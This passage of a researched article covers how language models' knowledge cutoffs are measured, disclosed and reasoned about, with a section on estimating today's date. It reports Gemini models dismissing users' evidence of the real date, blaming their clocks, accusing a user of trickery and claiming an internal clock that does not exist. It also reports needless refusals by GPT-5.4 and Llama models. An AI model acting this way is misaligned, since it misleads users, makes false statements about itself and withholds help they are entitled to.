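Faulty removal of duplicates makes this worse. Developers' software often fails to recognize two versions of an article as duplicates when they differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Many copies of old versions therefore stay in the data, while the newest may appear only once. Even successful removal can move the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's makers deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a version of the Pythia model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

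The effective cutoff did not vary with size among Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion weights, or among LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. A company that runs several sizes of one model to get a second opinion would therefore be consulting models whose knowledge of Wikipedia is equally old.

The result applies mainly to sources that people revise. For *New York Times* articles, which the researchers grouped by publication date, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the crawls in the training data ended. Perplexity measures familiarity with wording, so a model could find a 2019 article the most predictable and still name the 2022 prime minister correctly. The models are also old. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to five more models, but outsiders can't check the causes without the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone said his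 team had also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify those findings.

### Finding the cutoff by asking questions

Pęzik and colleagues designed LLMLagBench to work on closed models too, since it needs only their answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions based on about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. They then picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. For example, the date of the actor Adan Canto's death qualified, unlike the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

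Each model answers all the questions and is told to write "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores closely matched those of two people. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It splits the timeline into segments with scores as similar as possible, and adds a penalty for each extra split so that it ignores random dips. The researchers count refusals separately, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events can seem not to have learned about them even when it has.

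Six of the 35 models show the range of results:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
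| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The developers' dates are mostly close to the last measured drop, but they are six months late for Kimi K2 and ten months late for gpt-oss-120b. The cutoffs that the models themselves give are much less accurate. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before OpenAI's date. OpenChat 3.5 also gave September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Both models may have learned the date from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online, but that is a guess.

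A model can also overstate how recent its knowledge is. In a test meant for financial research, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, though the model claimed to know about events until early 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. LLMLagBench placed the same model's last drop in performance at September 2023, more than two years later than the financial test did. The results probably differ because LLMLagBench used questions about widely reported news and the financial test used questions about more obscure facts, so neither date is the model's true cutoff.

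Many models in LLMLagBench have two drops. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may reflect stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, might have had a first round of training on data up to early 2023 and then a more selective update. But this doesn't explain well why eleven models from nine developers have a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, because nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web data that all the companies use may become sparser. If the data is the cause, models from rival developers have the same gap, and a fleet that mixes them will still miss the same events.

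The models tested also differed widely in how often they declined to answer once their knowledge ran out. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions. gpt-oss-120b declined 32% and mostly got the rest wrong, with an average score of 0.19 out of 2. A correct cutoff in the prompt should matter more for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which rarely declines on its own.

### The dates that companies publish

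The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The form for this summary has fields for when the data was collected. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists July 2026 as the latest date on which the company acquired or collected data, and March 2024 to July 2026 as the period in which its crawler collected web pages.

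The form has no field for a reliable cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page that compares several models, gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Opus 5, two months before the date in the legal summary. This gap is expected because a collection date is only an upper limit on what a model can know. *Dated Data* showed that a page collected in 2023 can contain text from 2016.

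California's AB 2013, a law on training data passed in 2024, also focuses on collection. It requires developers to publish when they collected the data, whether they are still collecting it, and when they first used each dataset. These dates help people work out whether a company could have used a particular document, but are much less useful for judging whether a model's account of the tax code is current.

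Outside assessors have found other gaps in the summaries. The Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5*, gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because the summary names no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

Beyond what the law requires, disclosure varies by company. *FinCutBench* compared measured boundaries with official dates for ten models. The Claude and Gemini dates were close to the measurements. For the four Qwen models, the researchers found neither an explicit knowledge cutoff nor an overall training-data cutoff in the company's documents. For DeepSeek V4.1, they found a date of May 2025 for some material and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026, which is too wide to be much use to a programmer.

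A company's own pages can also give different cutoff dates or omit them. In July 2025, Anthropic gave March 2025 as the date up to which Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable", while Pęzik and colleagues recorded January 2025 from another Anthropic page. Anthropic's more recent overview of its current models lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for the separate reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs. At the end of November, the hub had summaries of three of those models, but none included a cutoff (Anthropic, 2026).

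### Answering as someone from the cutoff would

Documentation can't change what a model writes, so Anthropic also puts the cutoff in the prompt for its website and apps. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells the model that its reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, the same month that the company gives developers, and asks it to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date.

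The comparison gives the model both dates and a way to use them together. Suppose the conversation takes place in December 2026. A well-informed person who had heard no news since June would calculate ages and deadlines from December. If asked who holds an office, they would name the last holder they knew of and add that this might have changed. If told about an unfamiliar event from October, they wouldn't insist it never happened. Anthropic also makes much of this explicit, telling the model to give its latest information about current officeholders, note that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search.

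This wording should help with a mistake that a bare cutoff date leaves open. A model told only that its knowledge ends in June could still treat June as the present. The phrase about talking to someone from a later date makes the gap explicit. (A model with no clock can also use its cutoff to estimate the present, which is a separate technique.)

The wording has weaknesses, though. An informed person in June 2026 would know the news of May and June especially well, while a model's training data probably covers those months thinly. Copies that imitate such a person closely could therefore be too confident about the last few months before the cutoff. As with a clock tool, the model also has to identify which questions depend on time. Anthropic asks it to mention the cutoff only when relevant, but also to flag any knowledge that newer events could have made outdated. If it wrongly treats a question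 as timeless, it will add no warning.

Anthropic also instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. The Haiku 4.5 prompt contains a similar rule for events after January 2025. This prevents all copies from denying true news. Claude 4.6 would have denied true news about the American president without a sentence in its prompt on the subject. But the rule also means that no copy will firmly reject false news. A user who invents a resignation and dates it to August 2026 should get the same noncommittal reply as a user who reports a real resignation.

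Published instructions also don't show how well the model follows them. A company that builds on the API has to write its own instructions, and it may get the date wrong.

### A wrong label in every prompt

The clearest example of a wrong date comes from OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and declined to "state reliably" facts from after that date. The user traced the date to OpenAI's system prompt, not the developer's. Another participant, who had reproduced the behaviour, pointed out that the documented cutoff was 31 August 2025 and promised to raise the problem with "the team".

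The label was therefore about 14 months too early. GPT-5.4 had learned from text written in those months, but a copy that took the label literally would deny knowing any of it. Suppose a company has 10,000 copies check contracts against a regulation published in January 2025. Without the label, most copies might recall the regulation, though some would get details wrong. Every copy that followed the label would instead reply that the regulation is too recent for it to know. A vote among ten such copies wouldn't catch the error because all ten would give the same reply, and nothing in the developer's own instructions would explain why.

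The thread contains a few people's reports and no count of refusals, so it is less clear how often this happened in practice. One participant could still get news up to June 2025 without web search, so the label evidently didn't suppress everything. As of 2 May 2026, nobody had posted a correction or follow-up in the thread. The mistaken date matches the cutoff in OpenAI's gpt-oss template, so it may be a default that someone forgot to update, but nobody in the thread established that.

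Research on false cutoffs suggests that telling a model its cutoff has a partial effect. Researchers who want a model to "forecast" past events without using later knowledge sometimes tell it to behave as though its knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models could set aside later facts, later meanings of words and later events that bear on a question only indirectly, and found that the instruction only partly worked. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), models kept to an assumed cutoff better when the prompt had them recall relevant knowledge before answering. This helped most when the later knowledge was only causally related to the question.

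This suggests that copies in a fleet with a wrong label may refuse direct questions about the disputed months, while what they learned about those months still influences their other answers. An operator who sees the refusals could wrongly conclude that the model learned nothing about events after June 2024.

A training cutoff label that is too late is probably more dangerous than one that is too early. An early label causes needless disclaimers and searches, which users notice and report, as they did with GPT-5.4. With a late label, a model may take its ignorance of an event as evidence that the event didn't happen. If it has no memory of a drug recall from a month that the prompt wrongly includes in its training period, it could answer that there was no recall, and other copies would give the same answer. A developer who isn't sure of the date should therefore choose the earlier one. Asking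 the model a few dozen questions about dated events, as LLMLagBench does on a larger scale, would expose a 14-month error before the label reached users.

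## Estimating today's date when no clock is available

When a copy of a model isn't given the date, it usually answers with a year from its training. It could do better by reasoning forward from its training cutoff. Developers release a model some months after its training data ends and then keep it in service for a year or more, so the current date is almost certainly later than the newest events in that data.

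Training models to reason this way is only a proposal. Nobody appears to have published a test of a model trained to do it, so the evidence is about the individual steps and how current models get them wrong.

### From the cutoff to the present

The model starts from its cutoff *C*, adds the delay *D* between the cutoff and the release, and then adds *S*, the time it has been in service when a request arrives. The present date *T* is

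$$T = C + D + S.$$

The model doesn't know any of these exactly, so it needs a probability distribution for each. If the three are independent, the probability that the present is month *t* is

$$P(T=t)=\sum_{c}\sum_{d}P(C=c)\,P(D=d)\,P(S=t-c-d),$$

which adds up every combination of cutoff, delay and time in service that leads to *t*.

Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 December 2025. Its developer releases it three months later and withdraws it twelve months after that, and users send the same number of requests every day in between. A request is then equally likely to arrive at any time from 3 to 15 months after the cutoff. The mean is 9 months, so the best single estimate of the date is the end of September 2026, with a standard deviation of about three and a half months.

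Nine of the model's twelve months in service fall in 2026 and the other three in 2027, so it should assign a probability of 75% to 2026, 25% to 2027, and zero to 2025. A model that answers "2025" because its newest training text comes from that year would be wrong every day it is in service.

Real delays vary much more. For 22 models, Pęzik and colleagues list a release date and a single cutoff stated by the developer. The gap between the two ranges from about one month, for Kimi K2, to 14 months, for GPT-3.5, with a median between seven and eight months. Three months is well below the median but still realistic, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a January cutoff. How long a model stays in use is harder to predict, especially for open models, which people can keep running for as long as they like.

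### Dates in files and messages

The model can then update its estimate on any dates it sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a date *t* after seeing evidence *E* is

$$P(t\mid E)\propto P(E\mid t)\,P(t),$$

where *P*(*t*) is the estimate from the cutoff and *P*(*E* | *t*) is how likely the evidence would be if today were *t*.

Suppose someone gives the model in the example an invoice dated 10 November 2026. Unless the sender postdated it, today can't be earlier than that date, which leaves 141 days until the end of March 2027. If the model treats those days as equally likely, the chance that it is still 2026 falls to 36%, and the best guess for the year becomes 2027. But people mostly ask about recent documents. If pasted invoices are a month old on average, and older ones are steadily rarer (an exponential distribution), the chance that it is still 2026 is 82%.

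A model needs a rough idea of how old each kind of document usually is when the model sees it. An archive that takes in 100 records a month is very informative, because its newest record is usually less than a day old. The agents in the first section's invented archives could have worked out the right year from that record alone. A news page gives only the earliest possible date, because people also read old news. Some documents contain future dates, such as a passport's expiry date or the date of a planned meeting, and a model that mistook one of these for today's date would guess too late.

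### How to answer "What year is it?"

A good answer gives a best guess and a range. The model in the example could reply, "It's probably 2026, though it could be early 2027. I can't see a clock, so if the date matters, I'd need you to tell me." Saying only that it can't know the year would be accurate but not very helpful, because the model can rule out most years. If the user wants a single year, the model should answer 2026.

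The range also shows when the model needs the exact date. A certificate that expired in January 2026 has expired on every date in the range, so the model can answer immediately. If the certificate expires in December 2026, the answer depends on where in the range today falls, so the model should ask for the date or call a clock tool.

### Models often place their own cutoff too early

All of this depends on the model correctly identifying its own cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked the 22 models for their cutoffs, 16 gave an earlier date than their developers had stated, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Two of the six were Llama 3.1 models, whose template includes the cutoff in the prompt, so they may have repeated it from there.

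One possible reason a model dates its training cutoff too early is that its training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, and the model might judge the cutoff by where its knowledge becomes patchy.

Some measurements fit this explanation. In the verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues, the implied year was earlier than the year the data ended for eight of 13 pre-trained models, the same for four, and later for one. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to news questions averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from February 2023 to December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. The model's own estimate of its cutoff was April 2024, in the middle of the period with the 0.93 average.

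Thin coverage may account for a few months of error in a model's claimed cutoff, but the errors of Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b, at two or three years, are too large for it to explain. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, with no drop around the date it claimed, and gpt-oss-120b's claimed cutoff was two years before its only measured drop. Those dates more likely came from text about older models. Cheng and colleagues found old copies of Wikipedia pages in recent crawls, and old copies of web pages could also make a model's knowledge of some subjects seem to end early.

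Adding a fixed correction to every model's guess would make some guesses worse. When the cutoff is measured by the last drop in performance instead of the developer's date, nine of 34 models placed their cutoff too late, including Llama 3.1 8B by nine months. Developers know roughly when the data ends, so teaching the model that date makes more sense than having the model infer it. A good estimate of the delay since the cutoff is of little use to a model that doesn't know its cutoff. If gpt-oss-120b added nine months to the cutoff in its answers, it would place the present in June 2022, more than three years before its release.

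### When a model rejects the true date

A model can also keep its assumed date after a user tells it the right one. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a user reported that Gemini 2.5, while reasoning about a script, described timestamps from 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user told the model that it was 3 April 2025, it considered in its reasoning whether the user had made a typo, was mistaken, was testing it or had a wrong clock, but not whether it had made an error itself. It replied that its "internal system clock" gave the date as 3 April 2024, although it has no such clock.

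The mistake can waste people's time. Another user in the thread was troubleshooting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a network. The model repeatedly attributed the problem to a wrong date in that system, and the user looked for the fault before realising that the model had the date wrong.

In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a thread on the same forum, a user gave Gemini 2.5 the date, a link to a website that shows the time, and a screenshot of a phone. The model still gave the date as May 2024, reported that the website showed the same, and called the screenshot "hypothetical". One user reported that the model ignored a date in the system instruction, while another who put the date there got the right date and correct reasoning about an experiment's schedule.

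These are only a few people's reports, but Bayes' rule shows what is odd about them. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is 2024 and gives 2025 the remaining 1%. If it is 2024, one user in 100 writes 2025 by mistake. When a user says it is 2025, the odds become

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{0.99\times 0.01}=1,$$

so the two years are now equally likely. A phone screenshot with its own one-in-100 chance of being wrong would then raise the probability of 2025 to 99%. Even a very confident model should therefore change its answer after two pieces of independent evidence.

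Two things could prevent that. The model may give 2025 a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. Or it may have an explanation that covers all the evidence at once, such as that the whole conversation is a test or a piece of fiction. In that case, a screenshot showing 2025 is what one would expect to see, and a second screenshot adds nothing. Gemini's description of the screenshot as hypothetical looks like an explanation of this second kind.

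The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, and it accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date and accepted that it was 2025 only after a search. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users replied to Karpathy with similar stories. The model hadn't been released yet, so the gap of at least ten months between the end of its training data and the conversation came entirely from the delay before release.

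Access to search didn't end the problem. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in which the model treated current news as satire or a simulation, even though it had the date in its prompt and search results. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but it used time and tokens reasoning about the present as a hypothetical scenario. There seems to be no systematic test of how often newer models do this.

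Zahran and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment by searching for the dates that most disturbed each model's output. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions fell 36.5 points when its prompt contained a date in the year 3846. The Llama models often refused to answer and questioned the date. With a date in 1963, refusals made up 61% of the answers that Llama 3.2 3B changed from right to wrong on exam questions and formatting tasks. A model has good reason to doubt that the year is 3846, but it should still answer questions that have nothing to do with the date.

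The models may refuse partly because they compare the date with the cutoff in the prompt. When the researchers moved that cutoff so that 1963 came after it, most of Llama 3.2's loss of accuracy disappeared. But a cutoff in the year 3000, which still left 1963 before it, also removed 40–61% of the loss, so the order of the two dates can't fully explain the refusals. No date in 2024–2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models. That is reassuring about ordinary dates, although the test measured whether the models answered correctly, not whether they accepted the date as true.

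### Scoring a range of dates

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more certain of one year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the average probability OLMo2-1B assigned to the year it gave rose from 6% to 60%. A developer who wants a realistic range of years needs a way to score the whole distribution over years.

The nearest existing method estimates when old texts were written. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models imitate English writing from 1831 to 1930. To check whether an imitation fits its period, they trained a smaller model on 66,000 passages written by people between 1700 and the 2020s. This model estimates a text's date by assigning a probability to each of the 36 decades between 1680 and 2040.

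The training target for a passage from 1883 is a bell curve centred on that year, with a standard deviation of 15 years, instead of a single correct bin. The loss is therefore small when the model chooses a neighbouring decade and much larger when it misses by a century. No author appears in both the training and the test passages, so the model can't do well just by recognising a writer from the training passages.

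To score the result, Underwood and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F,t)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(s)-\mathbf{1}\{s\ge t\}\bigr)^2\,ds.$$

*F*(*s*) is the probability the model gives to the true date being no later than *s*. The term after the minus sign is 0 for dates before the true date *t* and 1 from then on. The score measures the gap between the two in units of time, and lower is better. If the model puts all its probability on one date, the score is how far that date is from *t*. The score averaged 16.7 years on passages from 1831 to 1930 that the model hadn't seen in training.

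CRPS is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they really hold. The example with a present 3 to 15 months after the cutoff shows how this works:

| Model's estimate, in months after the cutoff | Average score, in months |
|---|---|
| 0, with certainty | 9.00 |
| 9, with certainty | 3.00 |
| anywhere from 8 to 10 | 2.69 |
| anywhere from 3 to 15 | **2.00** |
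| anywhere from 0 to 18 | 2.17 |

The correct range scores best. An overly precise estimate scores lower than a range that is somewhat too wide, and assuming that today's date is the training cutoff scores lowest.

Underwood's model recognises a period by its style, which wouldn't help a language model estimate how long ago its own training ended. A developer could borrow the bell-curve targets and the scoring rule, but would need different data, such as logs from earlier models, which record how long after the cutoff each request arrived. The developer could remove the date from those requests, train the new model to estimate it, and test the model on requests from a later period. The developer would still be assuming that the new model will stay in service about as long as the old ones did.

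### One assumption about delay in every copy

Suppose training has taught every copy of a model to assume that today is nine months after the training cutoff. If the model was released *d* months after the cutoff and has been in service for *a* months, the estimate is off by 9 − *d* − *a* months. A positive result means the estimate is ahead of the true date.

| Months in service | Real delay of 3 months | Real delay of 7.5 months |
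|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |
| 6 | correct | 4.5 months behind |
| 12 | 6 months behind | 10.5 months behind |
| 24 | 18 months behind | 22.5 months behind |

Every copy that sees no other dates makes the same error on a given day, and the error changes as the model ages. An estimate that is too late at launch could be too early a year later, even if nobody has changed the model. If the delay is longer than the developer assumed, every copy's estimate falls further behind the true date.

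Even if the range is well calibrated, every copy can be wrong at the same time. In the original example, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 4.2 to 13.8 months after the cutoff. That range contains the true date for 80% of the model's year in service. But every copy uses the same range, so all of them would be wrong for the first five weeks after release and the last five weeks before withdrawal.

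Dates in files make the copies' errors less alike, because different copies see different files. A copy that reads this morning's email can correct its estimate in a way that a copy with only a poem can't. But the copies still share an assumption about how old a file is likely to be, and if that assumption is wrong, it will bias every copy that relies on files.

An operator who is willing to edit the prompt every month to correct the estimate could more easily put today's date there. The estimate is most useful where nobody maintains the prompt, which is also where a model is likely to stay in use longest. A copy of Llama 3.1 that added nine months to its stated cutoff of December 2023 would have placed the present in September 2024, two months after the model's release. By October 2026, its estimate would be about two years behind, compared with nearly three for a copy that assumed the present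 was its cutoff date.

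## Judging whether a remembered fact is still true

A model that has today's date and its own cutoff can work out how old its knowledge is, but age alone doesn't show which facts have expired, because facts go out of date at different speeds. After two years, a capital city is almost certainly still the capital, but the latest version of a piece of software has almost certainly been replaced. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alaska, which will probably have the same capital in twenty years, though nobody can say who its governor will be.

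To tell such facts apart, a model needs an estimate of fact duration, the length of time a fact of a given kind usually stays true. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduces the idea of predicting this duration. In the paper's example, the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens has a duration of four years.

### The chance that a fact has survived

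The simplest assumption is that a fact is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has already lasted. Let λ (lambda) be its rate of change per month and *S*(*t*) the probability that it is still true after *t* months. In each short stretch of time, *S* shrinks in proportion to λ, so

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\lambda S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(t)=\exp(-\lambda t).$$

A fact that changes at a constant rate of λ per month lasts 1/λ months on average. If λ = 0.05, the fact has roughly a 5% chance of changing each month and lasts 20 months on average. The probability that it still holds nine months after the cutoff is exp(−0.45), or 64%.

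A model without a clock has only a distribution over dates, so it has to average over them. In the previous section's main example, the present was equally likely to be any time from 3 to 15 months after the cutoff. The probability that the fact still holds is then

$$\frac{1}{12}\int_{3}^{15} e^{-0.05t}\,dt=\frac{e^{-0.15}-e^{-0.75}}{12\times 0.05}\approx 0.65.$$

That 65% is an average over a period in which the true figure falls from 86% to 47%. The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of fact (the durations here are only illustrative):

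| Remembered fact | Average duration | Chance that it still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 1,000 years | 99.9% |
| A company's chief executive | 6 years | 88% |
| The fact in the example | 20 months | 65% |
| The latest version of a software library | 3 months | 9% |

A model that attaches the same warning to all four answers is too cautious about the capital and far too confident about the software.

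### Elections, tax years and other fixed dates

Many facts don't change at a constant rate. Suppose a governor's four-year term ends on 1 January 2027 and the law bars another term. A model that has data up to the end of 2025 and assumes one change every 48 months will estimate a 78% chance that the governor is still in office on both 31 December 2026 and 2 January 2027. The right answers are close to 100% for the first date and zero for the second.

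The model could do better if it used the date the governor took office, because a term that began three years ago has only one year left. Zhang and Choi left start dates out of their method for simplicity and list this among its weaknesses. They also mention facts that change earlier than expected, and kinds of fact whose usual duration shifts over time. For example, the title of world's tallest building passes to a new building more often as technology advances.

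A scheduled tax change is easier to judge if the model has read the law. If a parliament voted in 2025 to raise a tax rate starting on 6 April 2026, the training data can contain the new rate before it applies. The model needs only today's date to choose between the old rate and the new one. If it doesn't know the date, it should give both rates and say when the change takes effect.

### Answer, qualify, search or decline

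The chance that an answer is right depends on how likely the model is to remember the fact correctly and how likely the fact is to still be true. If those chances are 92% and 65%, the answer has about a 60% chance of being right. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points for some threshold *t*. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right earns on average

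$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a 1970 paper by Chow for the general result that answering only above such a threshold is optimal. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

Real assistants have two more options. They can qualify an answer ("at the end of 2025 it was Smith, but that may have changed"), or they can search. Suppose the points are as follows:

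| Action | If memory is right | If memory is wrong | Average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | +1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Answer with a qualification | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Search first | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for searching assumes that a search gives the right answer 95% of the time and deducts a tenth of a point for the time and money it takes. With these numbers, a model that can search should do so unless it is at least 92.5% sure. A model that can't search should answer plainly above 87%, qualify its answer between 40% and 87%, and decline below 40%. It would give a qualified answer about the chief executive in the earlier table and decline to answer about the software version.

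All these limits depend on the stakes. A wrong answer about a football manager does little harm, so a plain answer may be fine at 60% confidence, but a wrong answer about a drug's approved dose could do enough harm to justify a search even at 99%. The operator usually has more information about the stakes than the model does.

### Models that grow less certain about later years

Dhingra and colleagues at Google tried to teach a model how quickly different facts go out of date. They further trained T5, a model that fills in blanks in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version with the year in front of every passage, in the form "year: 2014", and another on the same passages without the year. They then tested both versions on data from 2019 and 2020.

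TempLAMA is a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers vary by year. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. On questions about 2019–20, a language model trained on text labeled with its year scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, and a version trained without the labels scored 19.8. No version could predict a change that came after its training data. The model trained with year labels did better because it kept giving old answers that were still right.

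The researchers also took questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for each year from 2019 to 2029. All the models became less confident in the 2018 answer. The dated version's confidence fell faster on questions whose answer had changed at least once during 2010–20 than on the rest, apparently because it had learned that a fact that has changed before is likely to change again.

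In a smaller test, Dhingra and colleagues used 86 questions about the future whose answers were all cities or countries. Some were about things that move every year, such as the NBA All-Star Game, and others were about things that never move, such as the Space Needle in Seattle. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when the probability is spread over many. For the dated version, entropy rose fastest on the things that change often and stayed nearly flat on the others until 2022, after which it began to rise even for landmarks. An earlier version of T5, without the extra news training, had the same low entropy for every kind of question and every year, so its confidence did not fall as its knowledge aged.

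This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote the 86 questions themselves, and entropy also depends on how many answers a question could have. The version trained without years also ranked the three groups correctly, so some of the benefit came from training on news spread evenly over nine years.

### Predicting how long each fact lasts

Zhang and Choi trained a second, smaller model to estimate how long facts stay true, without changing the first model's knowledge. Its input is a statement followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks, and it assigns probabilities to 13 durations from seconds to centuries. Most of its useful training examples came from Wikidata, a public database that records when one holder of a post or title replaced another. Examples from news stories, such as a goalkeeper signing a 12-month contract, helped much less. The best versions came within three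 years of the true duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average.

They then used the estimate to lower the answering model's confidence. If *c* is the original confidence and *m* is the time since training, the new confidence is

$$c_m=c\sum_{d\ge m}P(d),$$

where *P*(*d*) is the probability that the fact lasts for duration *d*. The sum does the same job as exp(−λ*t*), but it doesn't assume a constant rate.

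The test used 322 questions and two systems trained in 2018. One was a version of T5 that answered from memory, and the other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. By 2021, the answers to 157 of the questions had changed. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% for T5 and from 37.9% to 17.1% for DPR, but both systems stayed nearly as confident as before. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that proved right:

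| Confidence used | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Lowered by the same amount for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Lowered according to predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Set to zero for answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Zhang and Choi's duration method cut the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. They describe the improvement as 50–60%, but only the version with perfect knowledge of the changes reached 56% for T5 and 60% for DPR. Most of the gain came from lowering confidence in every answer, especially for DPR. Predicted durations did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for separating them went from 0.766 to 0.765 for T5 and from 0.629 to 0.654 for DPR.

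The estimates were more useful for deciding when to search. In one arrangement, T5 answered from memory unless its answer was estimated to be at least 50% likely to have changed, in which case DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This arrangement searched on 45.7% of questions and was about as accurate as searching every time (20.5% compared with 19.6%, a difference of about three questions).

### Recent tests of confidence and abstention

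Newer research on confidence mostly uses facts that don't change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes claims whose truth varies over time. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. Confidence that the researchers adjusted externally was off by only 3 to 11 points, and it was a better predictor of when the models would decline to answer than unadjusted confidence was. Results like these help with ordinary uncertainty, but a model can be justifiably confident about what it read even if the fact has since changed.

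Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on facts that had changed. The models were most certain of correct answers, less certain of outdated ones, and least certain of invented ones. Screening for high uncertainty missed 55% of the outdated answers, and the models were more confident in 31% of outdated answers than in the median correct answer.

A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, scored between 0.83 and 0.95 after training on examples of facts that had changed, while the usual signals stayed near 0.5. A model can't contain news from after its training, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change, or that the question concerns a year beyond the training data. The test covered heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, all of which change often. It is unclear how well such a probe would work on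 facts that seldom change, or on models larger than those tested, which had 2 to 9 billion weights.

A good probability is useful only if the model acts on it. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short trivia questions, with the threshold rule stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models decline more.

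The models reacted to the wording and almost ignored the threshold, even when Moon told them how likely a proposed answer was to be right. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed stating the rule this way, tested four frontier models. According to Moon, those models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always declines.

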